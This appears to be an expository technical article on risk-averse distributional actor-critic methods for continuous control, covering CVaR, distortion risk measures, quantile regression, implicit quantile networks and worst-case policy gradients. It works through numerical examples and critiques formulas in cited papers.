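# Risk-averse distributional actor-critics for continuous control, compared with policies trained against a disturbance adversary

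## Return distributions, CVaR and distorted averages

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Most algorithms seek the highest average total reward, but a machine that does well on average can still occasionally fail badly. Risk-averse algorithms are more cautious. One family of them, the risk-averse distributional actor-critics, learns the distribution of total rewards that may follow an action, and chooses actions by an average that gives more weight to low totals. Another approach trains the agent in a simulator against an adversary, a second program that learns to push and disturb it. Engineers use both methods for continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a motor's torque. They hope that both will produce machines that cope better with trouble, but the two methods rest on different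 definitions of trouble.

### A robot that sometimes falls

In one continuous-control task, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. Many times a second, the agent receives the robot's state, which consists of its joint angles and speeds and its body's height and tilt. The agent responds with an action, a set of torques for the motors. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is positive for forward progress, with a small deduction for energy use and a large one for a fall. A fall also ends the episode, which is one attempt at walking. Small random forces act on the legs, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

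A continuous-control task can be modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

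The average return after action a in state s, if the agent follows its policy afterwards, is the action value Q(s,a). It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a)] + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

The value of an action is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent can therefore learn from single steps, by moving its estimate for the current state towards the reward it receives plus its discounted estimate for the next state.

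In a video game with a handful of buttons, a program can compute Q for each button and press the best. Torques vary continuously, so a program cannot list them all. An actor-critic method therefore uses two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of a state and action, and the actor outputs the action. The gradient of the critic's estimate shows in which direction a small change of torque would raise the value. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this setting, with continuous states and actions and transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

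### The return distribution

Suppose the robot falls in one walk out of ten. Q averages the returns from the falls and the good walks into a single number, which may not match the return of any actual walk. A distributional critic instead predicts the return distribution, Z(s,a), whose mean is Q(s,a). Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the game Space Invaders. For three actions that fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game, the learned distributions put considerable probability on a return of zero, separate from the higher returns of survival.

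Z can be described by its quantile function, F⁻¹(τ). For each fraction τ between 0 and 1, this function gives the smallest return z such that at least a fraction τ of outcomes lie at or below z. F⁻¹(0.5) is the median, and F⁻¹(0.1) is the upper edge of the worst tenth of walks.

The return distribution has a Bellman equation of its own:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R(s,a) + γ Z(S′,A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not be equal on any particular walk. The right-hand side has three sources of randomness: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there. The equation becomes a learning rule if we start with any guess at the distributions, compute the right-hand side from it, and use the result as the next guess.

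Whether this procedure converges depends on how one measures the distance between two guesses. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the average gap between two quantile functions. For two lists of ten equally likely returns, one sorts both lists, pairs them off from worst to best, and averages the absolute differences. Bellemare and colleagues take the largest such distance over all states and actions, and prove that for a fixed policy each round of updating multiplies it by at most γ. Adding the same reward to both distributions leaves the gap unchanged, discounting multiplies it by γ, and averaging over next states cannot widen it. An operation with this property is a contraction, and repeating it leads from any starting guess to the same answer, here the policy's true return distribution. Not all distances shrink this way. Total variation, for example, measures how little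 two distributions overlap, and two separate points still don't overlap after discounting has moved them closer together.

Policy evaluation estimates the returns of a fixed policy. In control, the agent also improves the policy, by assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest estimated mean. The guarantee then fails, as a small example from Bellemare and colleagues shows. State 1 always leads to state 2, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, a mean of 0.01. Suppose the estimate is wrong only for the second action, where it has 0.99 or −1.01. Its distance from the truth is 0.02. But the second action's estimated mean is now −0.01, so the update picks the first action, and the estimated return at state 1 becomes 0 with certainty. That distribution is at distance 1 from the true one, so without discounting, a single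 update has increased the error fiftyfold.

The means generally converge to the optimal values even when the distributions do not, and in the same example their error falls from 0.02 to 0.01. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* that this guarantee does not carry over when the agent chooses by CVaR. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recalls from the 2017 results that the distributions also converge if the optimal policy is unique. If two policies are equally good, the updates can alternate between them forever. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland's textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the full theory.

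### Value at risk and CVaR

An agent that maximises the mean return will accept a fall in one walk out of ten if the other nine are fast enough. If it guards against the worst conceivable outcome instead, it may do best by standing still. Engineers want a setting between these two, so that the robot walks at a useful speed but still tries to avoid falling.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, puts the trouble with the mean in terms of money: an agent that maximises it is indifferent between a sure 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. For the robot, imagine that from a certain state a long stride leads to one of ten equally likely returns:

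−20, 20, 60, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110, 115, 140

The first is a fall and the next two are bad stumbles. The mean is 80.

Value at risk at level α is the quantile F⁻¹(α). At α = 0.3 it is 60, the third-worst return. It is a crude measure of risk because it does not depend on how bad the returns below it are. If the penalty for the fall were 500 instead of 20, the value at risk would still be 60.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging everything up to that point:

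CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

At α = 0.1, the average includes only the fall, so CVaR is −20. At α = 0.3, CVaR is (−20 + 20 + 60)/3 = 20, but it would drop to −140 with the more severe fall. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst outcome.

Two definitions of CVaR can give different values when α falls partway through an outcome's probability. At α = 0.25, the integral covers the two worst returns and half the probability of the third-worst, which gives 12. *RiskQ* (2023) describes CVaR in words as the expectation of the values at or below the α-quantile, which would give 20. The two definitions agree when the return has a continuous distribution, as a robot's usually does.

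Papers also differ in what α measures. CVaR is most familiar from finance, where the variable is often a loss and the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes in a footnote that the lower tail should be averaged instead when maximising reward. Rawat writes CVaR₉₅ for the mean of the worst 5 per cent, which is α = 0.05 when α is the fraction averaged.

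### Distorted averages

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the tail and none to the rest. A distortion risk measure allows any division of the weight by rank. The idea comes from insurance mathematics. As *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026) sets out, it starts from a distortion function g, which never decreases and runs from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. Applied to cumulative probabilities, g gives the average

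∫₀¹ g′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ

in which the slope g′(τ) is the weight on the quantile at τ. The straight line g(τ) = τ weights all quantiles alike and gives the mean. A concave g, steep at first and flatter later, puts more weight on the low quantiles and so expresses caution. For CVaR the function is g(τ) = min(τ/α, 1), with slope 1/α up to α and zero beyond.

The actuary Shaun Wang proposed a smoother choice, g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula converts a fraction into a normal score, shifts the score by λ, and converts it back. *Robust Dynamic Bus Control* (2021) uses this measure and plots the weights for λ = 0.8. With that value, the score for τ = 0.1 shifts from −1.28 to −0.48, which gives g(0.1) = 0.315, so the worst tenth of outcomes receives 31.5 per cent of the weight. The second-worst return in a list of ten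 receives g(0.2) − g(0.1), and so on up the list. If the return is normally distributed, the Wang average is the mean minus λ standard deviations.

Applied to the ten returns of the long stride, the measures distribute their weight as follows.

| Return | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.3 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Wang, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.315 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.168 |
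| 60 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 105 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 110 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 115 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 140 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| **Weighted average** | **80** | **20** | **−20** | **42.8** |

Because CVaR gives the best return zero weight, raising that return from 140 to 1,000 would change neither CVaR figure, but it would raise the Wang average by about 16. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object to CVaR because it discards what the critic has learned about the distribution outside the lower tail. Their agent uses a free set of weights on the quantiles, much like a column of this table.

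A second notation is more common in reinforcement learning. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) keep the weights equal and change the fractions at which they evaluate the quantile function F⁻¹. They draw τ uniformly between 0 and 1, replace it with β(τ), and average F⁻¹(β(τ)). For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ, so every draw falls in the worst fraction α of outcomes. This suits a critic trained by quantile regression to output the quantile at any requested τ, since the degree of caution then depends only on which fractions are sampled.

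The two notations describe the same averages, and β is the inverse of g. Substituting u = β(τ) in the second average, ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(β(τ)) dτ, gives ∫ F⁻¹(u) (β⁻¹)′(u) du, which is the first formula with g = β⁻¹. For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ, so g(u) = u/α for u up to α. No draw lands above α, so g stays at 1 there, and g(u) = min(u/α, 1).

Because β is the inverse of g, its curve is that of g mirrored in the diagonal. A cautious g therefore lies above the diagonal and a cautious β below it. Wang's shift also changes sign, so an agent with λ = 0.8 in g has λ = −0.8 in β. In one line, the paper by Dabney and colleagues mistakenly weights the quantiles by the slope of β instead of the slope of g. For CVaR at 0.1, this would give a tenth of the mean, which is 8 for the long stride instead of the correct −20. The paper also equates concave distortions with risk aversion, which is true of g but false of β.

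For some curves, the choice of notation reverses the behaviour. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, has a weighting curve that exaggerates rare outcomes at both ends. With its usual parameter of 0.71, the worst tenth of outcomes receives about 17 per cent of the weight. Dabney and colleagues use the same formula for β, which gives the worst tenth less than 5 per cent. They correctly report that their version reduces the influence of the tails.

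A third convention applies a distortion h to survival probabilities, the chances of exceeding a given return. It is related to g by g(τ) = 1 − h(1 − τ). *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes CVaR this way, with a function that stays at zero until 1 − α and then rises to 1. Rawat combines min(τ/α, 1) with the weight h′(1 − τ), which makes sense for losses. Applied to returns, this combination would average the best outcomes, and the long stride would score 140 at α = 0.1.

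Expected utility theory is an older way to express caution than distortion. It transforms the returns, using a concave utility function for a risk-averse agent, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Under its independence axiom, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which one an agent prefers, but people consistently violate this axiom. The economist Menahem Yaari replaced it with an axiom about mixing the amounts of the outcomes, from which distorted averages follow. Distorted averages also have a practical attraction for engineers, because doubling every reward doubles the average and adding a constant to every return adds that constant, so neither change alters which action ranks highest.

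### How the level of caution changes the choice

Instead of the long stride, the robot could use a shuffle that always returns 50. The stride has the higher mean, 80 compared with 50. But the shuffle has the higher CVaR at α = 0.3, 50 compared with 20, and the higher Wang average, 50 compared with 42.8. The stride's CVaR reaches 50 at α = 0.54, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at any lower α will choose the shuffle.

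Zhou and colleagues use a more lopsided pair of actions. One pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of 89, and the other pays −5 for certain. At α = 0.1 the gamble's CVaR is −10, so an agent that maximizes CVaR takes the sure loss. For α above 0.1 the gamble's CVaR is 100 − 11/α, which already exceeds −5 at α = 0.105, so the same agent would take the gamble if α were 0.11.

Such reversals can occur only when the two actions' quantile functions cross. Every distortion risk measure ranks one action at least as high as the other if and only if its quantile function lies at or above the other's at every τ, as *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The stride is better than the shuffle at most fractions but worse at the lowest two, so their ranking depends on which fractions α includes.

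A given α therefore does not correspond to a fixed behaviour. With α at 0.3, the robot shuffles in the first example and gambles in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe a practical difficulty for vehicles that navigate among currents and obstacles. Similar observations can hide quite different conditions, so the present observation alone is not enough to determine how careful to be. Existing systems either fix α in advance or tie it to a signal such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and somebody has to choose the rule.

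A robot that acts many times in one episode and applies CVaR to the remaining return at each step does not in general maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's return.

### Random outcomes and unknown dynamics

The return distribution describes how much outcomes vary when the same policy runs repeatedly under the same rules. Bellemare and colleagues state that it represents randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. Dabney and colleagues call this randomness intrinsic uncertainty and distinguish it from parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an estimate is right.

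This distinction matters for a robot that will leave the simulator. Suppose the simulator has no random forces, the floor has a fixed friction, and the policy always chooses the same torques in the same state. Every walk from a given start is then identical, so the true return distribution is a single point and its CVaR equals its mean at every α. An agent trained with α = 0.01 learns nothing more than one trained with α = 1. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and the robot may fall on it every time, but no choice of α accounts for this because it never occurred in training.

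Engineers can model some of what they don't know as randomness. If the simulator draws a new friction value at the start of each episode and does not include it in the state, the returns from slippery floors fall in the lower tail of Z. The distribution then covers the range of friction the engineers thought of, with the probabilities they assigned.

A learned return distribution can also be wider than the true one. Bellemare and colleagues trained their agent on deterministic Atari games, but the distributions it learned were often close to bell-shaped. They name several causes, including changes in the policy during training, the network's approximation error, and different situations that look the same to the agent. A risk-averse actor that averages the lower tail of such a distribution treats all of this spread as risk, although a better critic would remove part of it.

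## Implicit quantile networks: learning every quantile

Several risk-averse actor-critics for continuous control take their critic from the implicit quantile network (IQN), an agent for Atari video games that Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018. IQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which receives the screen image and outputs an estimated mean return for each action. IQN also takes a fraction τ as input and outputs, for each action, the return below which that fraction of outcomes lies. Since τ can be any number between 0 and 1, one network represents the whole quantile function, and averaging its outputs over small values of τ gives CVaR.

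### Quantile regression

Training such a network requires a measure of error that is smallest at a chosen quantile. Squared error is smallest at the mean. Quantile regression, which *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces to the statisticians Koenker and Bassett in 1978, uses a lopsided absolute error instead:

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u<0})

Here u is the observed return minus the estimate, and 1{u<0} equals 1 when the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. The loss increases by τ for each unit the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ for each unit it is too high.

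The ten returns of the long stride are −20, 20, 60, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 140. With τ = 0.25, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high three times as much per unit of error as one that is too low.

| Estimate | Cost from returns below it | Cost from returns above it | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 160 | 19 |
| 60 | 90 | 80 | 17 |
| 80 | 135 | 45 | 18 |

Between 20 and 60, raising the estimate by one unit adds 0.75 to the loss for each of the two returns below it and subtracts 0.25 for each of the eight above, a net decrease of 0.5. Between 60 and 80, three returns lie below the estimate and seven above, so each further unit adds 0.5. The loss is therefore smallest at 60, the 0.25 quantile. At τ = 0.3, the increases and decreases cancel between 60 and 80, so every estimate in that range is equally good. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning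 for Quantile MDPs*, point out that an estimator can then settle below the value at risk, which they define as the upper end of such an interval.

The agent can estimate the 0.25 quantile without a sorted list of returns. After each walk, it can raise its estimate by a quarter of a small step if the return was higher, or lower it by three quarters of a step if the return was lower. The estimate stops drifting when three in four walks have returns above it. Each update depends only on whether the return was above or below the estimate, not on how far.

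*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to return distributions. It uses the formula above, although its description in words swaps the two weights. The method was needed because the theory of distributional learning rests on the Wasserstein distance, which an agent cannot safely minimise from samples. Suppose a walk fails one time in ten, returning 0, and otherwise returns 1. If the agent predicts a failure rate p, the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and a single observed walk is p after a success and 1 − p after a failure. The average distance, 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), is smallest at p = 0, so the agent would learn that walks never fail. The quantile loss has no such bias, and the quantiles that minimise it also give the closest approximation in Wasserstein distance possible with a fixed number of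 equally likely returns.

The plain quantile loss has a kink at zero, where its gradient changes sign without first shrinking. "Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression" (2017) suggests that this may hamper neural networks. It replaces the absolute error with the Huber loss, which is ½u² for errors up to a threshold κ and κ(|u| − ½κ) beyond it, and keeps the different weights for overestimates and underestimates. IQN divides this quantile Huber loss by κ so that large errors have the same gradient as in the plain loss.

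The smoothing slightly changes what the network learns. If a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its quantile at 0.1 is 0, but the Huber version with κ = 1 gives 0.1. When returns vary by much less than κ, the estimates for low τ are too close to the mean, and a CVaR computed from them is too optimistic. The scale of the rewards can therefore affect a risk-averse agent's choices, even though rescaling doesn't change the ranking of actions by a distorted average itself.

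### One network for every fraction

The agent of 2017, called QR-DQN, outputs a fixed number of quantiles for each action. IQN instead draws fractions at random during training, which requires a way to feed τ into the network. A single number is a weak signal beside a screen image, and a simple linear function of τ did not work well enough in early experiments. Dabney and colleagues therefore expand τ into 64 cosines:

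φⱼ(τ) = ReLU(Σᵢ cos(πiτ) wᵢⱼ + bⱼ), with i from 0 to 63

The weights wᵢⱼ and bⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The slow waves distinguish low fractions from high ones, while the fast waves separate close neighbours. At i = 50, the cosine is −1 for τ = 0.1 and 0 for τ = 0.11. The network multiplies the resulting features, element by element, with those extracted from the image, and its last layers turn the product into one return per action. Multiplication forces τ and the image to interact early, which matters because only one hidden layer follows. Most of the variants tried still beat QR-DQN on six test games. The design does not force the output to rise with τ, so a trained network can place its 0.2 quantile below its 0.1 quantile.

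To learn from one step, the agent draws N fractions τᵢ for the present state and N′ fractions τ′ⱼ for the next, all uniformly between 0 and 1. It then forms every pairwise temporal-difference error, the gap between a target and a present estimate:

δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z_τ′ⱼ(s′,a*) − Z_τᵢ(s,a)

Z_τ is the network's output at τ, and a* is the action the agent would choose in the next state. Evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random fraction gives a random sample from the distribution, so each target is one possible return. The loss applies the quantile Huber formula to each error, with the weight for τᵢ, then sums over i and averages over j. As in DQN, the targets come from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly.

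For example, suppose the reward is 5, γ = 0.9, and two draws for the next state give returns of 10 and 100. The targets are then 14 and 95. Let the current estimates be 20 at τ = 0.1 and 90 at τ = 0.9.

| Present estimate | Error against 14 | Error against 95 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at τ = 0.1 | −6, weight 0.9 | 75, weight 0.1 | down |
| 90 at τ = 0.9 | −76, weight 0.1 | 5, weight 0.9 | up |

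The lower estimate moves down although the targets average 54.5, and the two estimates spread apart to cover the range of targets.

"Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning" tests values of N and N′ between 1 and 64. More samples sped up early learning, but eight of each gave most of the long-term benefit. An agent with one of each was expected to perform about as well as DQN, since it has only one error per step, but its later scores were about three times as high. Drawing a different τ each time evidently helps even without many comparisons at once.

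### Acting on the lower tail

To choose an action, IQN draws K fractions, applies the distortion β to each, and takes the action with the highest average

(1/K) Σₖ Z_β(τₖ)(s,a)

For CVaR, this means drawing the fractions uniformly between 0 and α. The experiments used K = 32, and at α = 0.1 all 32 draws fall in the worst tenth of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues start from the same estimate for their navigation agent, and also consider a fixed grid of evenly spaced fractions. On a grid of 32, only three fractions fall below 0.1.

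The distortion also affects the learning target, because the agent picks a* by the same cautious rule. The fractions τ′ⱼ are still drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the network learns the full distribution of returns for an agent that keeps acting cautiously. If the robot would shuffle in the next state, the target includes both good and bad returns from shuffling, in their usual proportions.

One can also train the network for the ordinary mean and change the sampling only at decision time. Rawat did this in a simulated warehouse that orders stock over ten periods, with occasional surges in demand. Over ten training runs, drawing τ between 0 and 0.05 gave a mean return of 36.4, compared with 34.9 for uniform sampling, and the mean of the worst twentieth of returns was −55.3 instead of −57.5. This is weak evidence that caution helps. The difference in mean return is less than two standard errors,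 and an exact solution that maximises the mean did better on both measures, with 40.4 and −51.5. Both learned policies ordered too much stock, and the cautious sampling brought the orders somewhat closer to the exact solution. The quantiles also assumed that the agent would return to neutral choices after the current one, but it kept choosing cautiously.

Either way, the result depends on the shape of the learned distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, warn that learning from the network's own estimates can distort the quantiles or make their spread collapse. If the spread collapses, CVaR approaches the mean, and an agent with a small α becomes almost risk-neutral. To prevent this, they raise the targets for fractions above the median and lower those below it by matching amounts, which widens the spread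 and preserves the mean. They report better results than earlier quantile methods in risk-sensitive navigation and Atari games.

### Risk settings on six Atari games

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tested the risk-neutral agent on 57 Atari games, then the standard benchmark. Its median score was 218 per cent of a human reference player's, compared with 193 per cent for QR-DQN and 230 per cent for Rainbow, which combined an earlier distributional agent with several other improvements.

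For the risk experiment, the researchers trained agents with different distortions on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. They judged every agent by its ordinary average score, whatever it had maximised in training. They expected, for instance, that a risk-seeking agent would explore more and benefit from it.

On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse settings clearly beat the neutral agent. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at α = 0.1, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version of Wang's measure scored well below the neutral agent on three of the six games. The weighting from prospect theory, which in this notation gives less weight to both tails, scored almost the same as neutral.

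*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* leaves open why caution can raise the mean score, but suggests that it may serve as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which in many games brings more points. Some explanation of this kind must hold, because a cautious agent could not achieve a higher mean score than an agent that maximised that mean perfectly. The risk-neutral agent learns imperfectly, and it maximises discounted rewards, whereas the score counts all points equally. Discounting makes it undervalue points that it could collect much later, and an aversion to early death may partly compensate.

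The experiment does not show that the risk-averse agents had fewer bad games, because it compares average scores, not the worst ones. Part of the spread that the agents avoided may also have been an artefact, as Bellemare and colleagues had found with learned distributions on deterministic games. The loss on Q*bert is also hard to interpret, because scores on that game vary enormously. In the paper's table of single training runs, risk-neutral IQN scored 25,750 and QR-DQN 572,510.

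### From a list of buttons to a torque

IQN needs a separate output for each action. An Atari joystick has at most 18 actions, but a robot with six motors and only ten torque settings for each would need a million outputs.

*QUOTA* (2018) describes an early solution for a fixed set of quantiles. Its critic takes the action as an input, and gradient ascent trains several actors, each to maximise a different part of the return distribution. Another actor maximises the mean and supplies the next action for the learning target. Unlike the cautious rule in IQN, the cautious actors do not affect this target.

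Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt IQN itself. Their critic receives the state, the action and τ, and outputs a single number, the return at that quantile. The actor proposes an action, and the critic evaluates it at K fractions drawn from the distorted distribution. Because the critic is a smooth function of the action almost everywhere, the chain rule gives the direction in which to change the actor's weights θ:

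(1/K) Σₖ ∂Z_τₖ(s,a)/∂a · ∂a/∂θ, with each τₖ between 0 and α for CVaR

Suppose that one more unit of torque would raise the best nine tenths of the quantiles by 2 each, because the robot walks faster, and lower the worst tenth by 8, because a stumble becomes a harder fall. The mean rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, so a risk-neutral actor increases the torque. At α = 0.1, the actor receives only the slope of −8 and reduces it. The actor supplies both the action the robot takes and the next action in the learning target, so neither requires a search over actions. The drawback is that the actor now depends on the critic's slopes as well as its values, and a small α takes those slopes from the part of the distribution with the fewest observed outcomes.

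Using a quantile critic does not by itself make an actor risk-averse. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), two such critics predict rewards and costs, but the actor is risk-neutral because it averages uniformly over all quantile fractions.

### What the paper left open

The 2017 work proved that for a fixed policy and a fixed grid of quantiles, a Bellman update followed by the best quantile approximation is a contraction. Rawat writes that IQN inherits this guarantee, but Dabney and colleagues, who introduced IQN, said it was unproved whether the result extends to a network that approximates the entire quantile function.

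They also asked whether quantile regression converges when the agent learns from sampled steps. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) later proved that the basic form of these updates converges with probability 1. The proof was difficult because the updates do not approximate a contraction and may have several fixed points.

The 2018 paper does not prove that learning settles on an optimal policy for a distorted average when the agent chooses actions by that average and those choices feed back into its targets. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that with CVaR, the agent can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

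## Worst-case policy gradients: a Gaussian critic for driving

A quantile critic can represent a return distribution of any shape. For simulated driving, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) uses a much simpler critic that assumes the return follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The mean and variance then describe the whole distribution, and a short formula converts them into CVaR. The car learns to turn left and to merge among other moving cars.

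### A critic with two outputs

For each state and action, the critic outputs the mean return Q(s,a) and the variance V(s,a), which is the average squared distance of the return from its mean. The mean obeys the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance has a similar recursion, which follows from writing the return as r + γZ′, where r is the immediate reward and Z′ the return from the next state on. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Expanding the square gives

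V(s,a) = r² + 2γr E[Q(s′,a′)] + γ² E[V(s′,a′) + Q(s′,a′)²] − Q(s,a)²

where E averages over next states and actions. Since Q(s,a) = r + γE[Q(s′,a′)], most terms cancel when the state and action fix the reward:

V(s,a) = γ² (E[V(s′,a′)] + Var[Q(s′,a′)])

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about which state comes next. Suppose a car pulls into a gap, and the next state is worth 100 if another driver brakes and 0 if not, with equal probability. With no immediate reward, discounting or later uncertainty, Q is 50 and the variance V is 2,500, so the standard deviation is 50.

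To train the critic, Tang and colleagues compare its output with the target from the recursion, using the 2-Wasserstein distance. This variant squares the gaps between two quantile functions, averages them and takes the square root. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the squared distance is simply

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the critic predicts a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 40, and the target has a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 36, the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. The paper uses this squared distance as its loss but presents it as the distance.

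The loss can underestimate the standard deviation when the agent learns from one sampled next state at a time, as it usually must when states are continuous. In the gap example, the variance target is 100² − 50² = 7,500 if the other driver brakes and 0² − 50² = −2,500 if not. These average to the correct variance, 2,500, but the loss compares standard deviations, and a negative target has no real square root. If the program replaces the negative target with zero, the standard deviation targets are 86.6 and 0. The loss is smallest at their average, 43.3, which is below the true value of 50.

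Rare events make this error much larger. If the next step has a 1% chance of a crash that lowers the return by 100, the return has a standard deviation of 9.95, but the sampled loss is smallest at a standard deviation of about 1. The same kind of bias led Dabney and colleagues to replace the Wasserstein distance with quantile regression.

### From mean and variance to CVaR

A normally distributed return equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal variable X. To find its CVaR, one therefore only needs the average of X over its lowest fraction α, which is (1/α) ∫ xφ(x) dx up to the cut-off Φ⁻¹(α). Here φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. The slope of φ at x is −xφ(x), so the integral is −φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), and

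CVaR at level α = Q(s,a) − k(α) √V(s,a), with k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

The agent subtracts k(α) standard deviations from the mean. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derive such formulas for the normal and many other distributions by integrating the quantile function in this way. They average the losses above the α-quantile, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

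The actor then follows the gradient of this expression with respect to its weights θ:

(∂Q/∂a − k(α)/(2√V) · ∂V/∂a) · ∂a/∂θ

The second term in the brackets is k(α) times the slope of the standard deviation. Suppose that accelerating slightly raises the mean of the return at a rate of 2 and its standard deviation at a rate of 1.5. At α = 0.02, k is 2.42 and the slope of CVaR is 2 − 3.63 = −1.63, so the actor learns to accelerate less. At α = 0.6, k is 0.64 and the slope is about +1, so it learns to accelerate more. With k = 0, the update is the same as in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard risk-neutral actor-critic. One network handles all values of α, so changing α can make the trained car drive more or less cautiously from the same state.

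Tang and colleagues support the update with a gradient theorem, but their proof assumes a deterministic policy and deterministic transitions. Under these assumptions the return has no variance, so the theorem covers only the case in which risk aversion makes no difference. When transitions are random, the chain rule still gives the slope of the critic's CVaR estimate, but the theorem doesn't prove that following this slope improves the policy's true CVaR.

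### A mistake in the printed formula

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* gives the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), but it should be φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. The average of a standard normal X below a cut-off z is −φ(z)/Φ(z), and the printed factor uses α as z. But α is the probability of falling below the cut-off, so the cut-off should be Φ⁻¹(α). The printed factor therefore gives the CVaR at level Φ(α) instead of α.

| α | Printed factor | Correct factor | True CVaR level of the printed factor |
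|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.84 |

Taken literally, the formula cannot produce a very cautious agent or a risk-neutral one. Its most cautious setting averages the worst half of outcomes, and its least cautious setting averages all but the best 16 per cent.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. The robot's long stride has a mean return of 80 and a standard deviation of 45.7, while the shuffle always returns 50. At α = 0.3, the stride's CVaR is 27 with the correct factor, so the robot shuffles. With the printed factor, the CVaR is 52, so the robot takes the stride.

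The paper links to no code, and its text does not show which form the experiments used. Both factors fall as α rises, so the agents have the same order from cautious to bold under either form. But the car labelled α = 0.02 may have maximised the mean of either its worst 2 per cent or its worst 51 per cent of outcomes.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), a later method with the same critic, gives the correct factor, φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. It adds a separate critic for safety costs to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, and takes the variance recursion and the Wasserstein loss from Tang and colleagues. Since a high cost is bad, it adds the factor times the standard deviation to the mean cost instead of subtracting it. The agent maximises reward while keeping this sum below a limit.

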